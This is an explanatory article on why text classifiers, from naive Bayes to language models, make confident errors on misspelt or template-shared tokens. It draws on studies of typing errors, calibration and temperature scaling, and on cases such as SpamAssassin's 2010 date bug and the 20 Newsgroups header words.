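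"Complaint" might occur in 10,000 of the insurer's letters, alongside many different words. Each occurrence pulls the embedding partly towards what the word generally indicates and partly towards the other words in that letter. Over 10,000 letters, the effects of those other words largely cancel out. If the occurrences were independent measurements of the same quantity, the error would shrink with the square root of their number, to a hundredth of a single measurement's error. Four independent occurrences would only halve it. The four "acount" letters share a template, so they do little better than one. The rest of the template, such as the branch's name or its usual subject, can become part of the embedding.

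The embedding of a token that never occurred in training stays at or near its random starting values. Researchers call tokens with too few occurrences undertrained. Developers often build the tokenizer's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string can have its own token but rarely or never appear in the training text. The network processes such a token's embedding like any other, and the effect on the prediction may be negligible or large, in either direction. Naive Bayes is safer in this one respect because it ignores the token.

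Subword tokenizers reduce the problem because pieces such as "com" are very common and have well-trained embeddings, but the combination of pieces can still be new. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with 25 million parameters, on simple children's stories without typing errors. Its tokens were single characters, so hardly any token could be undertrained. They then added typing errors to other stories of the same kind and examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activity into a list of separate features, most of which are inactive at any one time.

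The stories activated nearly 30% more features when every word contained an error than when the text was clean. The number rose almost steadily with the share of misspelt words. Suresh and colleagues regard the extra features as spurious because the clean text does not activate them. This is fairly direct evidence that familiar letters in an unfamiliar order can produce an abnormal internal state, and it suggests one way of detecting such documents. The evidence about wrong answers is weaker. In a larger model, accuracy fell as the number of extra features rose, but that does not prove that one caused the other.

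### Recovering the word from its context

A person reading "treat this letter as a complant" uses the context as well as the letters to recognise the last word, because the earlier words narrow down what it could be. Large language models learn to predict words from the surrounding text, so they can use context in a similar way.

Sperduti and Moreo tested how well context distinguishes words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". They took every sentence containing such a word from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, hid the word and compared BERT's scores for the candidates. BERT scored the right word highest in 96.6% of about 2.6 million sentences. For words that share all their letters in any order, such as "who" and "how", it did so in 97.0% of about 36 million.

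The test was easier than reading a misspelt letter, because BERT had to choose among a few given candidates and the rest of the sentence was clean. Words such as "form" and "from" also have different grammatical roles, so grammar alone will often identify the right one. A letter sorter may face a harder choice. In "I wish to make a complment about your staff", the misspelt word could be a misspelling of "compliment" or a worse misspelling of "complaint". Both fit the sentence equally well, and any words that could decide between them would have decided the class anyway. Context is most useful for recovering a word that the rest of the letter already implies, and the friendly customer's letter implies very little apart from the late payment.

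Large language models have a further advantage, because the text they learn from contains many misspellings. Zafar and Nowaczyk think this probably explains their result on finding personal details in misspelt text. They filled eight sentence templates with artificial details, ten times each, to get 80 examples such as "my name is jonh smth i live in san franciso". They compared tools by F1 score, which combines the share of a tool's findings that are correct with the share of the personal details it finds. A language model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.869. Presidio, which combines fixed patterns with a trained component, scored 0.659, and spaCy, a conventional trained tool, scored 0.522.

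The gap probably overstates the language model's advantage. Zafar and Nowaczyk scored each tool only on the types of detail that it fully supports. For spaCy these were people and places, and it did far worse on places. They also had no clean copies of the 80 examples. On a separate set of well-formed sentences, the language model still led, but by less, scoring 0.921 against 0.818 and 0.755 for the other tools.

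Across all seven kinds of messy text in the study, 68% of spaCy's findings were correct, about the same as on clean text, but it found only 71% of the details instead of 85%. When it failed to recognise something, it often returned nothing. A document classifier, however, normally has to assign a class to every letter, so when it loses a word, it decides from the remaining words.

### Typing errors in tests of language models

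Sperduti and Moreo's survey of misspellings distinguishes natural misspellings, which people made in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program generates. It adds a hybrid kind, where a program inserts real misspellings from a list into correct sentences. Most recent measurements on language models use synthetic errors because a program can produce the same question with and without them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, designed their misspellings to resemble real typing errors. Their program, which covers 12 languages, inserts, omits, swaps or replaces letters according to each language's keyboard layout. It chooses longer words more often and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. English-speaking judges rated an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences as natural,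 compared with 4.8 for a program that ignored the keyboard. The team then tested 18 openly available models at various error rates, up to seven errors per ten words.

Only one of the tasks tested, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, is classification in the strict sense. On that task, the Qwen models did almost as well with one error for every ten words as they did on clean text. The OLMo models, which were trained mainly on English, lost less than ten percentage points even at the highest error rate, although the test covered many languages. Performance on mathematics fell much more.

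The other two studies used multiple-choice questions. These resemble classification because the model selects one of a few options, but the options change between questions and the answer often depends on knowledge from outside the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested 11 models on 384 questions in Japanese. Suresh and colleagues used MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and MMLU-CF, a newer version whose makers designed it so that its questions would not have appeared in models' training data. Both teams altered only the questions, not the instructions.

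| Study and model | Test | Share with errors | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen models | Reading comprehension | 10% | just over 50% | about 45% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen models | Mathematics | 70% | about 40% | about 27% |
| Mibayashi and Ohshima, mean of 11 models | Japanese questions, two keys swapped | 10% | 60.9% | 56.2% |
| Mibayashi and Ohshima, mean of 11 models | Japanese questions, one wrong key | 10% | 60.9% | 54.2% |
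| Suresh and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 5% | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| Suresh and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-CF | 75% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| Suresh and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 5% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| Suresh and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 75% | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| Suresh and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | MMLU-CF | 75% | 65.3% | 59.5% |
| Suresh and colleagues, GPT-5-thinking-nano | MMLU | 5% | 91.3% | 86.5% |

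The MMLU figures are hard to reconcile. Errors in 5% of the words, which is two words in a question of 40, lowered Llama's score on MMLU by nearly 16 percentage points, but errors in 75% of the words lowered its score on MMLU-CF by only about seven. GPT-4o mini lost about seven points on MMLU as the share of misspelt words rose from zero to 5%, and only another six between 5% and 75%. If lost information caused these drops, scores should fall more evenly as the share of misspelt words rises.

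One possible explanation is that the models had seen the MMLU questions in training and partly memorized the answers, so that any change in wording disrupted their recall. Suresh and colleagues ran the second test to check this. They describe its results as similar but somewhat weaker, which seems to understate the difference. The errors they tested also include wrong capitals, which can change how a tokenizer splits a word even when the spelling is correct. For an insurer whose letters were not in any model's training data, the MMLU-CF results are probably the better guide, and they are much less alarming than the 5% figures.

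GPT-5-thinking-nano works through problems in writing before it answers. Most of these written steps suggested that it had detected the typing errors, but its accuracy fell by almost five points. So recognising a misspelling may not be enough to remove its effect on the answer.

The Japanese results show that the number of wrong keys is a poor measure of the damage. People usually type Japanese in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese script. The keys "sanka" produce the word for participation, but "sanak" produces a meaningless mixture of characters, so a single slip can make the whole word unreadable. But choosing the wrong one of several words that sound the same lowered the average only from 60.9% to 60.5%. In one question, the word for "currently" became "original sin", and the model still answered correctly.

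That seems to contradict the worry about tokens with misleading associations, because "original sin" has some. A language model can apparently often ignore them when the rest of the sentence is clear. But the average effect may have been small because the replacements came from a fixed list, which left questions without a listed word unchanged. Typing errors reduced accuracy most on common-sense questions, from 84.7% to 73.8% for swapped keys and 73.0% for wrong keys. Such questions tend to be short, and every question received at least one typing error, so a single error could remove a larger share of the evidence.

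The models in these tests are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not measure the strongest current systems. But an insurer might well use a small model to sort a million letters a month. The accuracy figures also do not show whether the models' confidence fell when their accuracy did.

### Why long documents usually survive

Older evidence on document classification is more reassuring. *How Much Noise in Text is too Much* trained naive Bayes on clean Reuters news articles and tested it on articles in which a program had misspelt between 0% and 100% of the words. The researchers also considered support vector machines (another standard method) and text from speech recognition, and concluded overall that such classifiers are "quite robust" even to heavy noise. They cite an earlier system that sorted abstracts of German technical reports and business letters about complaints.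 Its developers claimed scores of about 80% and described it as very robust against typing errors.

Repetition explains much of this. An article about wheat exports might contain "wheat", "grain", "harvest", "tonnes" and "export", and any one of them may be enough to identify the topic. If each word has the same independent chance *q* of being misspelt, and *m* words in the document would each be sufficient, then:

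probability of losing all the evidence = q^m

With *q* = 40%, the probability is 40% for a single such word and about 1% for five. The program's random errors are also unlikely to bias the classifier toward any particular class, because naive Bayes drops most of the misspelt forms.

The protection depends on *m*, and the friendly customer's letter has an *m* of one. Only one word is strong evidence, and the others favour the wrong label. Short messages are at risk for the same reason. The survey by Sperduti and Moreo notes that misspellings did little harm when sorting carefully edited documents by topic, but that this was somewhat different for emails, forums and text messages. Sorting letters into "complaint" and "routine" may also be harder than sorting news by topic. A complaint about a late payment and a routine question about a payment share most of their vocabulary and can differ in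 only one or two words.

The formula also assumes the misspellings are independent. If a customer believes the word is spelt "complant", she will write it that way each time, so five mentions protect the letter no better than one, and the probability of losing them all is *q*. A misspelling in a template removes the protection altogether, since every copy contains the same error.

Natural misspellings repeat in other ways too. *How Much Noise in Text is too Much* also used real text from customer service centres, including summaries of about 25,000 telephone calls that agents typed in a hurry. One summary contains "BILL NOT RECD". If many agents write "RECD" for "received", the abbreviation occurs often in training and gets its own weight. A classifier can then handle it as well as the correct spelling, provided the training data contains enough examples from every class in which it will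 later occur.

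## Why the wrong prediction comes with high confidence

A confidence threshold protects the insurer only from low-confidence errors. The "acount" letters pass the threshold because confidence depends on how strongly the learned weights of a letter's words favour one class, not on how many training letters those weights came from.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier first calculates a score for each class, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

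probability of a class = e^(its score) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all classes)

With two classes, the result depends only on the gap *m* between the higher score and the lower one:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m))

The gap between the two classes' log-probabilities is the natural logarithm of the odds, so in naive Bayes and logistic regression each word's weight adds to it or subtracts from it.

| Gap *m* | Odds | Confidence |
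|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2.94 | 19 to 1 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

Above the insurer's 95% threshold, even a large change in the evidence barely changes the confidence. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audits models that return probabilities for a list of options without writing any text. In one example, an emergency patient's notes contain two warning signs. Deleting one might cut the gap from 4.5 to 2.8, but would lower the confidence only from 98.9% to 94.3%.

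In the earlier naive Bayes example with *a* = 0.01, the other words of a complaint favoured "complaint" by 10 to 1, a gap of 2.3. The word "acount" added 6.0 in the opposite direction, which left a gap of 3.7 towards "routine" and a confidence of 97.6%. A word that occurs ten thousand times as often in the training data can have the same effect. If "enclosed" occurred 40,100 times in routine letters and 100 times in complaints, its factor would be 401, the same as that of "acount". Replacing "acount" with "enclosed" in the letter would leave the confidence at 97.6%.

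The two weights differ in how easily they would change, which the 97.6% confidence does not reflect. One more training complaint containing "enclosed" would lower that word's factor from 401 to 397 and the confidence to 97.5%. A single training complaint containing "acount" would lower that word's factor to about 4, and the classifier would then label the letter a complaint with 72% confidence.

A calculation that does take the amount of data into account appears in another audit of such models, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026). It starts from the assumption that every value of the true share is equally likely. After *n* cases with the same outcome and none with the other, the true share is, with 95% probability, above:

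lower limit = 0.05^(1 ÷ (n + 1))

Brom uses this formula to set thresholds, but it also applies to a single word. Four routine letters out of four support only the claim that at least 55% of letters containing "acount" are routine. Supporting a claim of at least 95% would take 58 out of 58. Even 55% is more than the four letters support, because they share a template and the formula assumes independent cases.

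The "confidence" that a product returns is not always the softmax probability. Delaunay found that four of the audited models return a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are, so a prediction with a probability of 89.6% came with a "confidence" of 0.632. Jev, a commercial model that Brom tested, uses another formula. With two classes, a probability of 95% becomes 0.90 under Jev's formula and 0.71 under the one Delaunay describes. All three numbers rank two-class predictions in the same order, and none takes into account the number of training examples. But an insurer that set its threshold at 0.95 without checking the formula would get a stricter threshold than it intended.

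### Evidence counted more than once

The double counting that affected "San" and "Francisco" also makes naive Bayes overconfident. If a five-word closing sentence is three times as common in routine letters as in complaints, it should move even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of a routine letter, or 75%. Naive Bayes multiplies five factors of 3, one for each word, and gets 243 to 1, or 99.6%.

Longer letters contain more of this repetition, so the classifier's confidence tends to be close to 100% whether its prediction is right or wrong. The repetition also inflates confidence when a misspelling has removed the decisive word. In the friendly letter with "complant", the remaining words favoured "routine" by 25 to 1, which gives a confidence of 96.2%. If the classifier reached those odds by counting one piece of 5-to-1 evidence twice, the confidence should have been 83.3%, and a clerk would have opened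 the letter.

Logistic regression avoids much of this by fitting all the weights together, but joint fitting does not help with "acount" if the penalty on large weights is weak.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of neural network becomes highly confident, rather than moving towards an even split, when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

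These networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the scores are a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by a larger and larger number α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where the gap between the two scores grows steadily with α. If the gap is 0.5α + 1, for example, the confidence is 82% at α = 1, 99.8% at α = 10 and 99.998% at α = 20. The proof holds for almost every starting input, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in the region.

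Hein and colleagues also showed that a radial basis function network gives every class about the same probability when the input is far from all the stored training examples, because its scores depend on the distance to them. They also trained ordinary networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, which greatly reduced the networks' confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of pictures. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class to the network. This class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the training data, so the network's confidence in the original classes cannot become arbitrarily high.

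It is doubtful how much of this applies to misspelt letters. The theorem does not directly cover images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a maximum. Raw word counts have no maximum, so pasting a letter ten times into one file would produce an input with α = 10. But a single misspelling in a 300-word letter is a small change that does not move the input far from the original. The theorem also leaves out some steps in language models, such as attention. Even so, ordinary training does not specifically teach a network to lower its confidence when the input contains an unfamiliar token.

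### How calibration hides a small slice

A classifier is calibrated if 95% of its predictions with 95% confidence are right, 99% of those with 99% confidence, and so on. Brom stresses that calibration describes groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single one. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so its highest value, 1.00, means at least 99.5%. Jev returned 1.00 for 728 Portuguese requests and was right on 724 of them (99.45%), which is compatible with calibration at that level even though the other four predictions were wrong.

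The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and calculates:

calibration error = the sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Suppose that the predictions for 600,000 of the insurer's million monthly letters have a confidence above 95% and fall into one bin. Their mean confidence is 99%, and 99% of them would be right without the "acount" problem. The 90 extra errors lower the accuracy by 90 ÷ 600,000, or 0.015 percentage points, to 98.985%. Because the bin holds 60% of the letters, the calibration error rises by 0.009 percentage points, even though all 90 affected letters are misclassified with a confidence above 95%.

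The errors can even make the classifier look better calibrated. The formula averages over the whole bin before comparing accuracy with confidence, so overconfidence on some letters offsets underconfidence on others. If the classifier was right on the other letters slightly more often than its confidence implied, the 90 errors would bring average accuracy closer to average confidence.

An overall calibration figure can also hide poor calibration in groups much larger than the "acount" letters. Brom tested Laya, a model with openly available weights, on short Portuguese requests. After recalibration, one version had a calibration error of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Part of the difference is due to chance, which raises the measured error in small groups. A stricter standard, called multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within each of a list of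 groups. But someone has to draw up that list, and an insurer that did not know about the misspelling would be unlikely to include "letters containing 'acount'".

### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling. The developers divide all scores by one number, the temperature *T*, which they choose to fit labelled documents that they kept out of training. With two classes:

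confidence after scaling = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m/T))

At *T* = 2, a gap of 5 becomes 2.5, and the confidence drops from 99.3% to 92.4%. For the complaint containing "acount", which has a gap of 3.7, the confidence drops from 97.6% to 86%, so the complaint goes to a clerk.

The insurer could have had the same result by raising its threshold instead of scaling. After scaling, a letter needs an original gap of 5.89 to reach 95%, which is the same as requiring 99.7% before scaling. Every other letter with an original gap between 2.94 and 5.89 now goes to the clerks too, and nearly all of those may be correct. If the clerks cannot cope, the insurer will lower the threshold. Dividing by *T* leaves the letters in the same order, so once the threshold is low enough to let through as many letters as before, it lets through the same ones.

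Temperature scaling can also raise confidence. Brom's fitted temperatures ranged from 0.40 to 1.77, and a value below 1 corrects a model that is too cautious overall. At *T* = 0.40, a gap of 2 becomes 5, so the confidence of a wrong prediction rises from 88% to 99.3%. The insurer's developers would choose *T* to suit the whole sample, and 100 letters out of a million would have almost no effect on that choice.

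With three or more classes, scaling can change the order of documents by confidence. For example, if one document's best class leads its only serious rival by 3 points, and another's leads two rivals by 3.5 points each, their confidences are 95.3% and 94.3%. At *T* = 0.5 they become 99.75% and 99.82%, so the second document overtakes the first. In practice, for one version of Laya with five options per question, scaling raised the number of requests that Brom's gate could decide alone, at a target accuracy of 99%, from 180 to 277 in every 1,000.

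More elaborate formulas do no better with two classes if they start from the same probability. In *X-MAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three published formulas on classifiers that sort text messages into spam and legitimate, and all three rejected almost the same messages. Their own method identifies which words drove each prediction and compares that pattern with the patterns for correctly classified messages. It was particularly good at finding legitimate messages labelled as spam. The output probability tended to work better for spam labelled as legitimate, which is closer to a complaint filed as routine. The team had removed rare tokens from the data, so the experiment could not show how well either approach works on a word like "acount".

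### What happens to confidence on misspelt text

Not every misspelling leads to a confident error. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for analysing the errors of text classifiers and describes its use on a small language model that sorts users' requests into 150 types. The model failed about 22 to 25% of the tests that inserted typing errors. Several request types depended heavily on one word. For example, the model failed when "luggage" was misspelt in requests about lost luggage and when "rewards" was misspelt in requests to redeem them.

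Yet this model was underconfident. It classified 93.9% of the evaluation requests correctly, but its confidence never exceeded 90%, and its calibration error was 0.21. The insurer's threshold would have sent every request to a clerk. Even a threshold of 50% reduced the share of requests that got a wrong type from 5.8% to 1.6%, so most of the ordinary errors had low confidence scores.

Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues do not report the model's confidence on the failed typing tests, so the misspelt requests may have had higher or lower scores than the rest. Their case still shows that a model can be fragile without being overconfident in general. They suggest correcting the model's underconfidence with temperature scaling or a lower threshold, but either could let more of the typing failures through.

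Studies of misspelt text more often measure accuracy than confidence. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests a classifier much like the insurer's, logistic regression on weighted word counts, on medical abstracts with simulated scanning errors, and uses the F1 score as its main measure. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares BERT with a model that reads text as an image, and reports how much accuracy each model loses to typing errors, as a percentage of its original accuracy. Neither measure distinguishes an error made at 51% confidence from one made at 99%.

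Brom tested a version of Laya that had extra training on 11,274 Portuguese requests and had to choose one of five purposes for each request. A program looked for the single typing error that most reduced the probability of the original decision, then added further errors in the same way. One error was enough to change the decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests, and three changed 77.5%. Among the decisions that changed, the median confidence before any error was 99.99%. High confidence on the correctly spelt text therefore did not mean that the decision would survive a misspelling.

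For the insurer, the confidence after the misspelling matters more, and here the result is less alarming. Brom gives three examples, selected by a fixed rule:

| Request | Misspelling | Confidence before | Confidence in the new, wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a question in Portuguese about a groomer for cats | "exiate" for "existe" | 99.93% | 92% |
| "open temperature" | "temprature" for "temperature" | 99.93% | 33% |
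| a request in Portuguese to delete a list | "eiminar" for "eliminar" and "lisha" for "lista" | 99.997% | 90% |

All three wrong decisions are below 95%, so the insurer's gate would have caught them. Three examples are too few to support a general rule, and the program deliberately picked harmful errors, which most typists do not. Even so, a single-letter error in the first example moved the odds of the original decision from about 1,400 to 1 in favour to at least 11 to 1 against. That moves the gap by at least 9.7, compared with 6.0 for "acount".

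Brom also tested random typing errors. A gate that kept its automatic decisions at least 95% accurate on clean text failed to do so in 11 of 12 conditions with typing errors or mixed noise. On clean Portuguese text, the model was accurate enough that the gate let almost every request through. The noise then lowered the model's overall accuracy from 97.3% by 2.4 to 5.7 percentage points. These failures are therefore weak evidence about errors at very high confidence.

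Delaunay measured calibration on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with random typing errors in 20% of the longer words. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, lost ten percentage points of accuracy, and 17% of its predictions changed, compared with between 5% and 8.3% for larger models. The smallest model's calibration error rose by only 0.030, with an uncertainty range from −0.02 to 0.09. It would probably have risen more if the model's confidence had stayed the same, so the model seems to have become less confident as well as less accurate.

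Correctly spelt text caused a bigger problem when it contained a misleading cue. In one of Delaunay's tests, the two sentences in each pair share most of their words, but in half the pairs the second sentence does not follow from the first. The smallest model was right on 66.3% of these pairs with a mean confidence of 87.6%, and its calibration error was 0.213. On a yes-or-no version of the test, typing errors slightly lowered the calibration error, perhaps because they broke up the word matches that misled the model, though the change was too small to be certain.

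This fits the difference between the insurer's two misspellings. The model has learned "acount" as a cue for the wrong class, so the word itself raises confidence in that class. "complant" removes evidence, which should often lower confidence, unless the remaining words strongly favour the wrong class, as they did in the friendly customer's letter.

Recalibration on clean text only partly helps when the text changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a correction table under six changes, including typing errors, and gives detailed figures for text in capital letters. Like misspellings, capitals can split familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. They reduced accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the clean text lowered the error to 0.169, and one fitted on the text in capitals lowered it to 0.116.

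Real misspellings seem to do less damage than artificial ones. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) took misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common ones and inserted them into mathematics problems for a language model. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. Confidence was already a weak guide on clean text, at 0.666, and the figure fell to 0.633 with real misspellings and to 0.575 when a program swapped letters. The swaps also garbled the numbers in the problems, which made the task itself harder.

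### Confidence from language models

Developers commonly get a confidence score from a general language model used as a classifier in one of two ways. They can read the probability that the model gives to the token naming the class, which comes from a softmax over its whole vocabulary. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which is generated as text like the rest of its output.

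Models often state far too high a confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small models on hard questions with ten options, and they answered 16 to 29% correctly. On average, their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a value near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. An insurer that applied its 95% threshold to such a number would accept almost every prediction.

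Stated probabilities are sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities, however. Delaunay tested both on clean text with Google's Gemma4-8B. On ordinary sentence pairs, the calibration error was 0.286 with token probabilities and 0.045 with stated ones. On pairs with misleading word overlap, the errors were 0.144 and 0.378, respectively. Requiring the model to state its probabilities also reduced its accuracy on the misleading pairs from 81% to 54%.

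These comparisons all used correctly spelt text, so they don't show how a misspelling affects stated confidence or token probabilities. If a model states nearly the same confidence for every document, a misspelling can hardly lower it. Token probabilities can fall further, but whether they fall far enough for the letter to be sent to a clerk probably depends, as with simpler classifiers, on what the rest of the letter suggests.

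## Why the errors come in groups and why ordinary tests miss them

A customer who types "acount" by accident affects one letter, but the branch's template puts the same misspelling into about 100 letters a month. The classifier applies the same learned weight each time, so it gets most of them wrong together. The pattern is hard to find because the insurer's old letters contain no sign of it, and the affected new letters are so rare that a random check will probably miss them.

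### Where shared tokens come from

Suppose each misspelling has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing confident errors. If 100 customers each make a different misspelling, the insurer can expect one error, and it would see five or more in fewer than one batch in 200. If a template puts the same misspelling into all 100 letters, the average is still about one error per batch, but 99 templates out of 100 cause no errors and the other causes errors in nearly every letter.

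Templates are only one source of shared tokens. *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (Apostolova and Kreek, 2018) describes how odd text gets into the old records on which companies train their classifiers. Companies scan documents with text-recognition programs of varying quality, and may switch programs over the years. Staff cut texts short without knowing how the records will later be used, and faulty conversions between character encodings garble the text. System messages and employees' notes on other matters get mixed in with the customers' words. Any of these can leave the same trace in every document from one office or year. For example, a scanner that reads "m" as "rn" would turn every "claim" into "clairn".

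The labels, too, often depend on events unrelated to the text. A company may take them from medical billing codes, which sometimes change for accounting reasons, or from the outcome of a lawsuit. If a company replaced its scanner in the same year as its billing codes, the new scanner's typical errors would be correlated with the new codes.

Correctly spelt words can also cause groups of errors. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that has strong positive weights for "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also for "animated" and "spielberg". Reviews of Steven Spielberg's films tend to include his name, so the classifier could label many negative reviews of a bad Spielberg film as positive.

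### When the source changes

While the branch used its template only for routine letters, "acount" helped the classifier a little because it indicated the right class. The errors began when the branch started using the template for complaints. The classifier hadn't changed, so its developers had no reason to test it again.

Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that statistical differences between old and new data are only symptoms of a change in how people create, collect and select the data. The usual terms for these symptoms are covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the classes stays the same, and concept drift, in which that relation changes. The "acount" letters fit either term, depending on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole letter, the relation is the same as before, since a letter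 that complains is still a complaint. If the input is only the word "acount", the relation has changed, since the share of complaints among letters containing it has gone from 0% to 100%. Neither term would help anyone trace the change to the branch, which supports Groh's argument, although his own examples are mostly about images.

The spam filter SpamAssassin went through a well-documented change of this kind. The filter adds up points from many rules and marks a message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, often 5. One rule was meant to catch dates far in the future, but its author wrote it to match any year from 2010 to 2099. According to jmason.ie's *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010), a post by one of the filter's developers, an automatic scoring run had given this rule 3.5 points. That score was presumably reasonable for the mail available at the time, when hardly anyone but a spammer would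 have used such a date.

On 1 January 2010, the date rule began to match all new mail. A user on a CentOS (2010) mailing list showed a message that the filter had marked as spam with 5.2 points, of which 3.4 came from the date rule and the rest from a rule for subject lines in capitals. Another user on the list had lost no legitimate mail, because the filter's trainable component had subtracted enough points to offset the date rule. In the same way, the other words in a long letter help offset one misleading token.

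The developers had known about the fault. According to *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug*, somebody reported it in November 2008, and a developer corrected it in the development version in June 2009 but forgot to copy the correction to the version that most people ran. In *NOTICE*, O'Shea (2010) told users that corrected rules had been available since about 19:00 UTC on 1 January.

A person wrote the date rule and only its points came from data, so the case is only partly an example of a learned association. The rule also affected so much mail that users noticed the error on the first day. If it had matched one message in 10,000, the error might have continued for years.

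### Header words and football tweets

A well-known case in document classification comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of nearly 20,000 messages to online discussion groups. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for showing which words drive a prediction and applied it to a classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The classifier correctly labelled 94% of the messages kept out of training, but its predictions relied partly on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

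Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects to see how the classifier would do on other data. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained after removal of misleading words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

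Random guessing would have classified half the web pages correctly, so the original classifier had learned little of use outside the newsgroups. A developer who went by held-out accuracy would still have chosen it. The headers do not explain the whole drop, because web pages differ from newsgroup messages in many ways and the cleaned version also lost nearly 20 points. Removing the headers would not have been enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

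Content moderation has produced a similar case. Only between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so researchers often find examples by searching for words that tend to accompany abuse. In 2019, the most widely used collection of these tweets had 16,165 tweets, many of them about women as football commentators. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that the words most strongly associated with abuse in it included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". They trained a classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were, so at least 65% of the tweets were misclassified. The confidence of those predictions is not known.

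In the same collection, two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. During training, any favourite phrase or odd spelling of that one account would look like evidence of racism. In another collection, from Facebook, common Arabic names such as "Nahid" were strongly associated with abuse.

"Posting" and "football" are common words in their collections, so these cases are easier to discover than "acount" and are not evidence about rare tokens. They do show how one source can tie a meaningless word to a class, and how a classifier can then score well in the usual test.

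### Test letters from the same source

Developers usually test a classifier on documents that they set aside at random before training. If the insurer set aside another 100,000 of its old letters, about four would contain "acount". They would all be routine, and the classifier would label them correctly. Measured this way, its accuracy for letters containing "acount" would be 100%, but for the letters that the branch now sends, it is 10% at most.

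Cross-validation has the same weakness. Developers divide the data into, say, ten parts and test on each part in turn after training on the rest. When one of the four "acount" letters is in the test part, at least one of the other three is almost certainly in the training parts, with the same label.

*Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) describes this problem in classifiers for abusive language. These classifiers were likely to label "You are a good woman" as sexist because of the word "woman", but the usual experiments often could not measure the fault because the test data had the same bias. Wiegand and colleagues measured it by testing a classifier on data from other sources. After training on a football-heavy collection, the classifier had an F1 score of 80.5 on that collection, but only 53.0 to 61.7 on five other collections of abusive and harmless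 posts.

A larger collection of old letters would not help. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show why with a simple model of biased data collection. Imagine a population of letters in which "acount" occurs equally often in both classes. Each time the collector comes across a complaint that contains the word, he throws it away with probability *r* and draws another letter. The routine letters all stay, so:

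share of "acount" letters in the collection that are routine = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 ÷ (2 − *r*)

The share is 50% when *r* = 0, 67% when *r* = 0.5, and 100% when *r* = 1. It does not depend on the number of letters, so collecting more in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of the biased share. The branch's old practice amounted to *r* = 1, because no complaint on that template reached the files.

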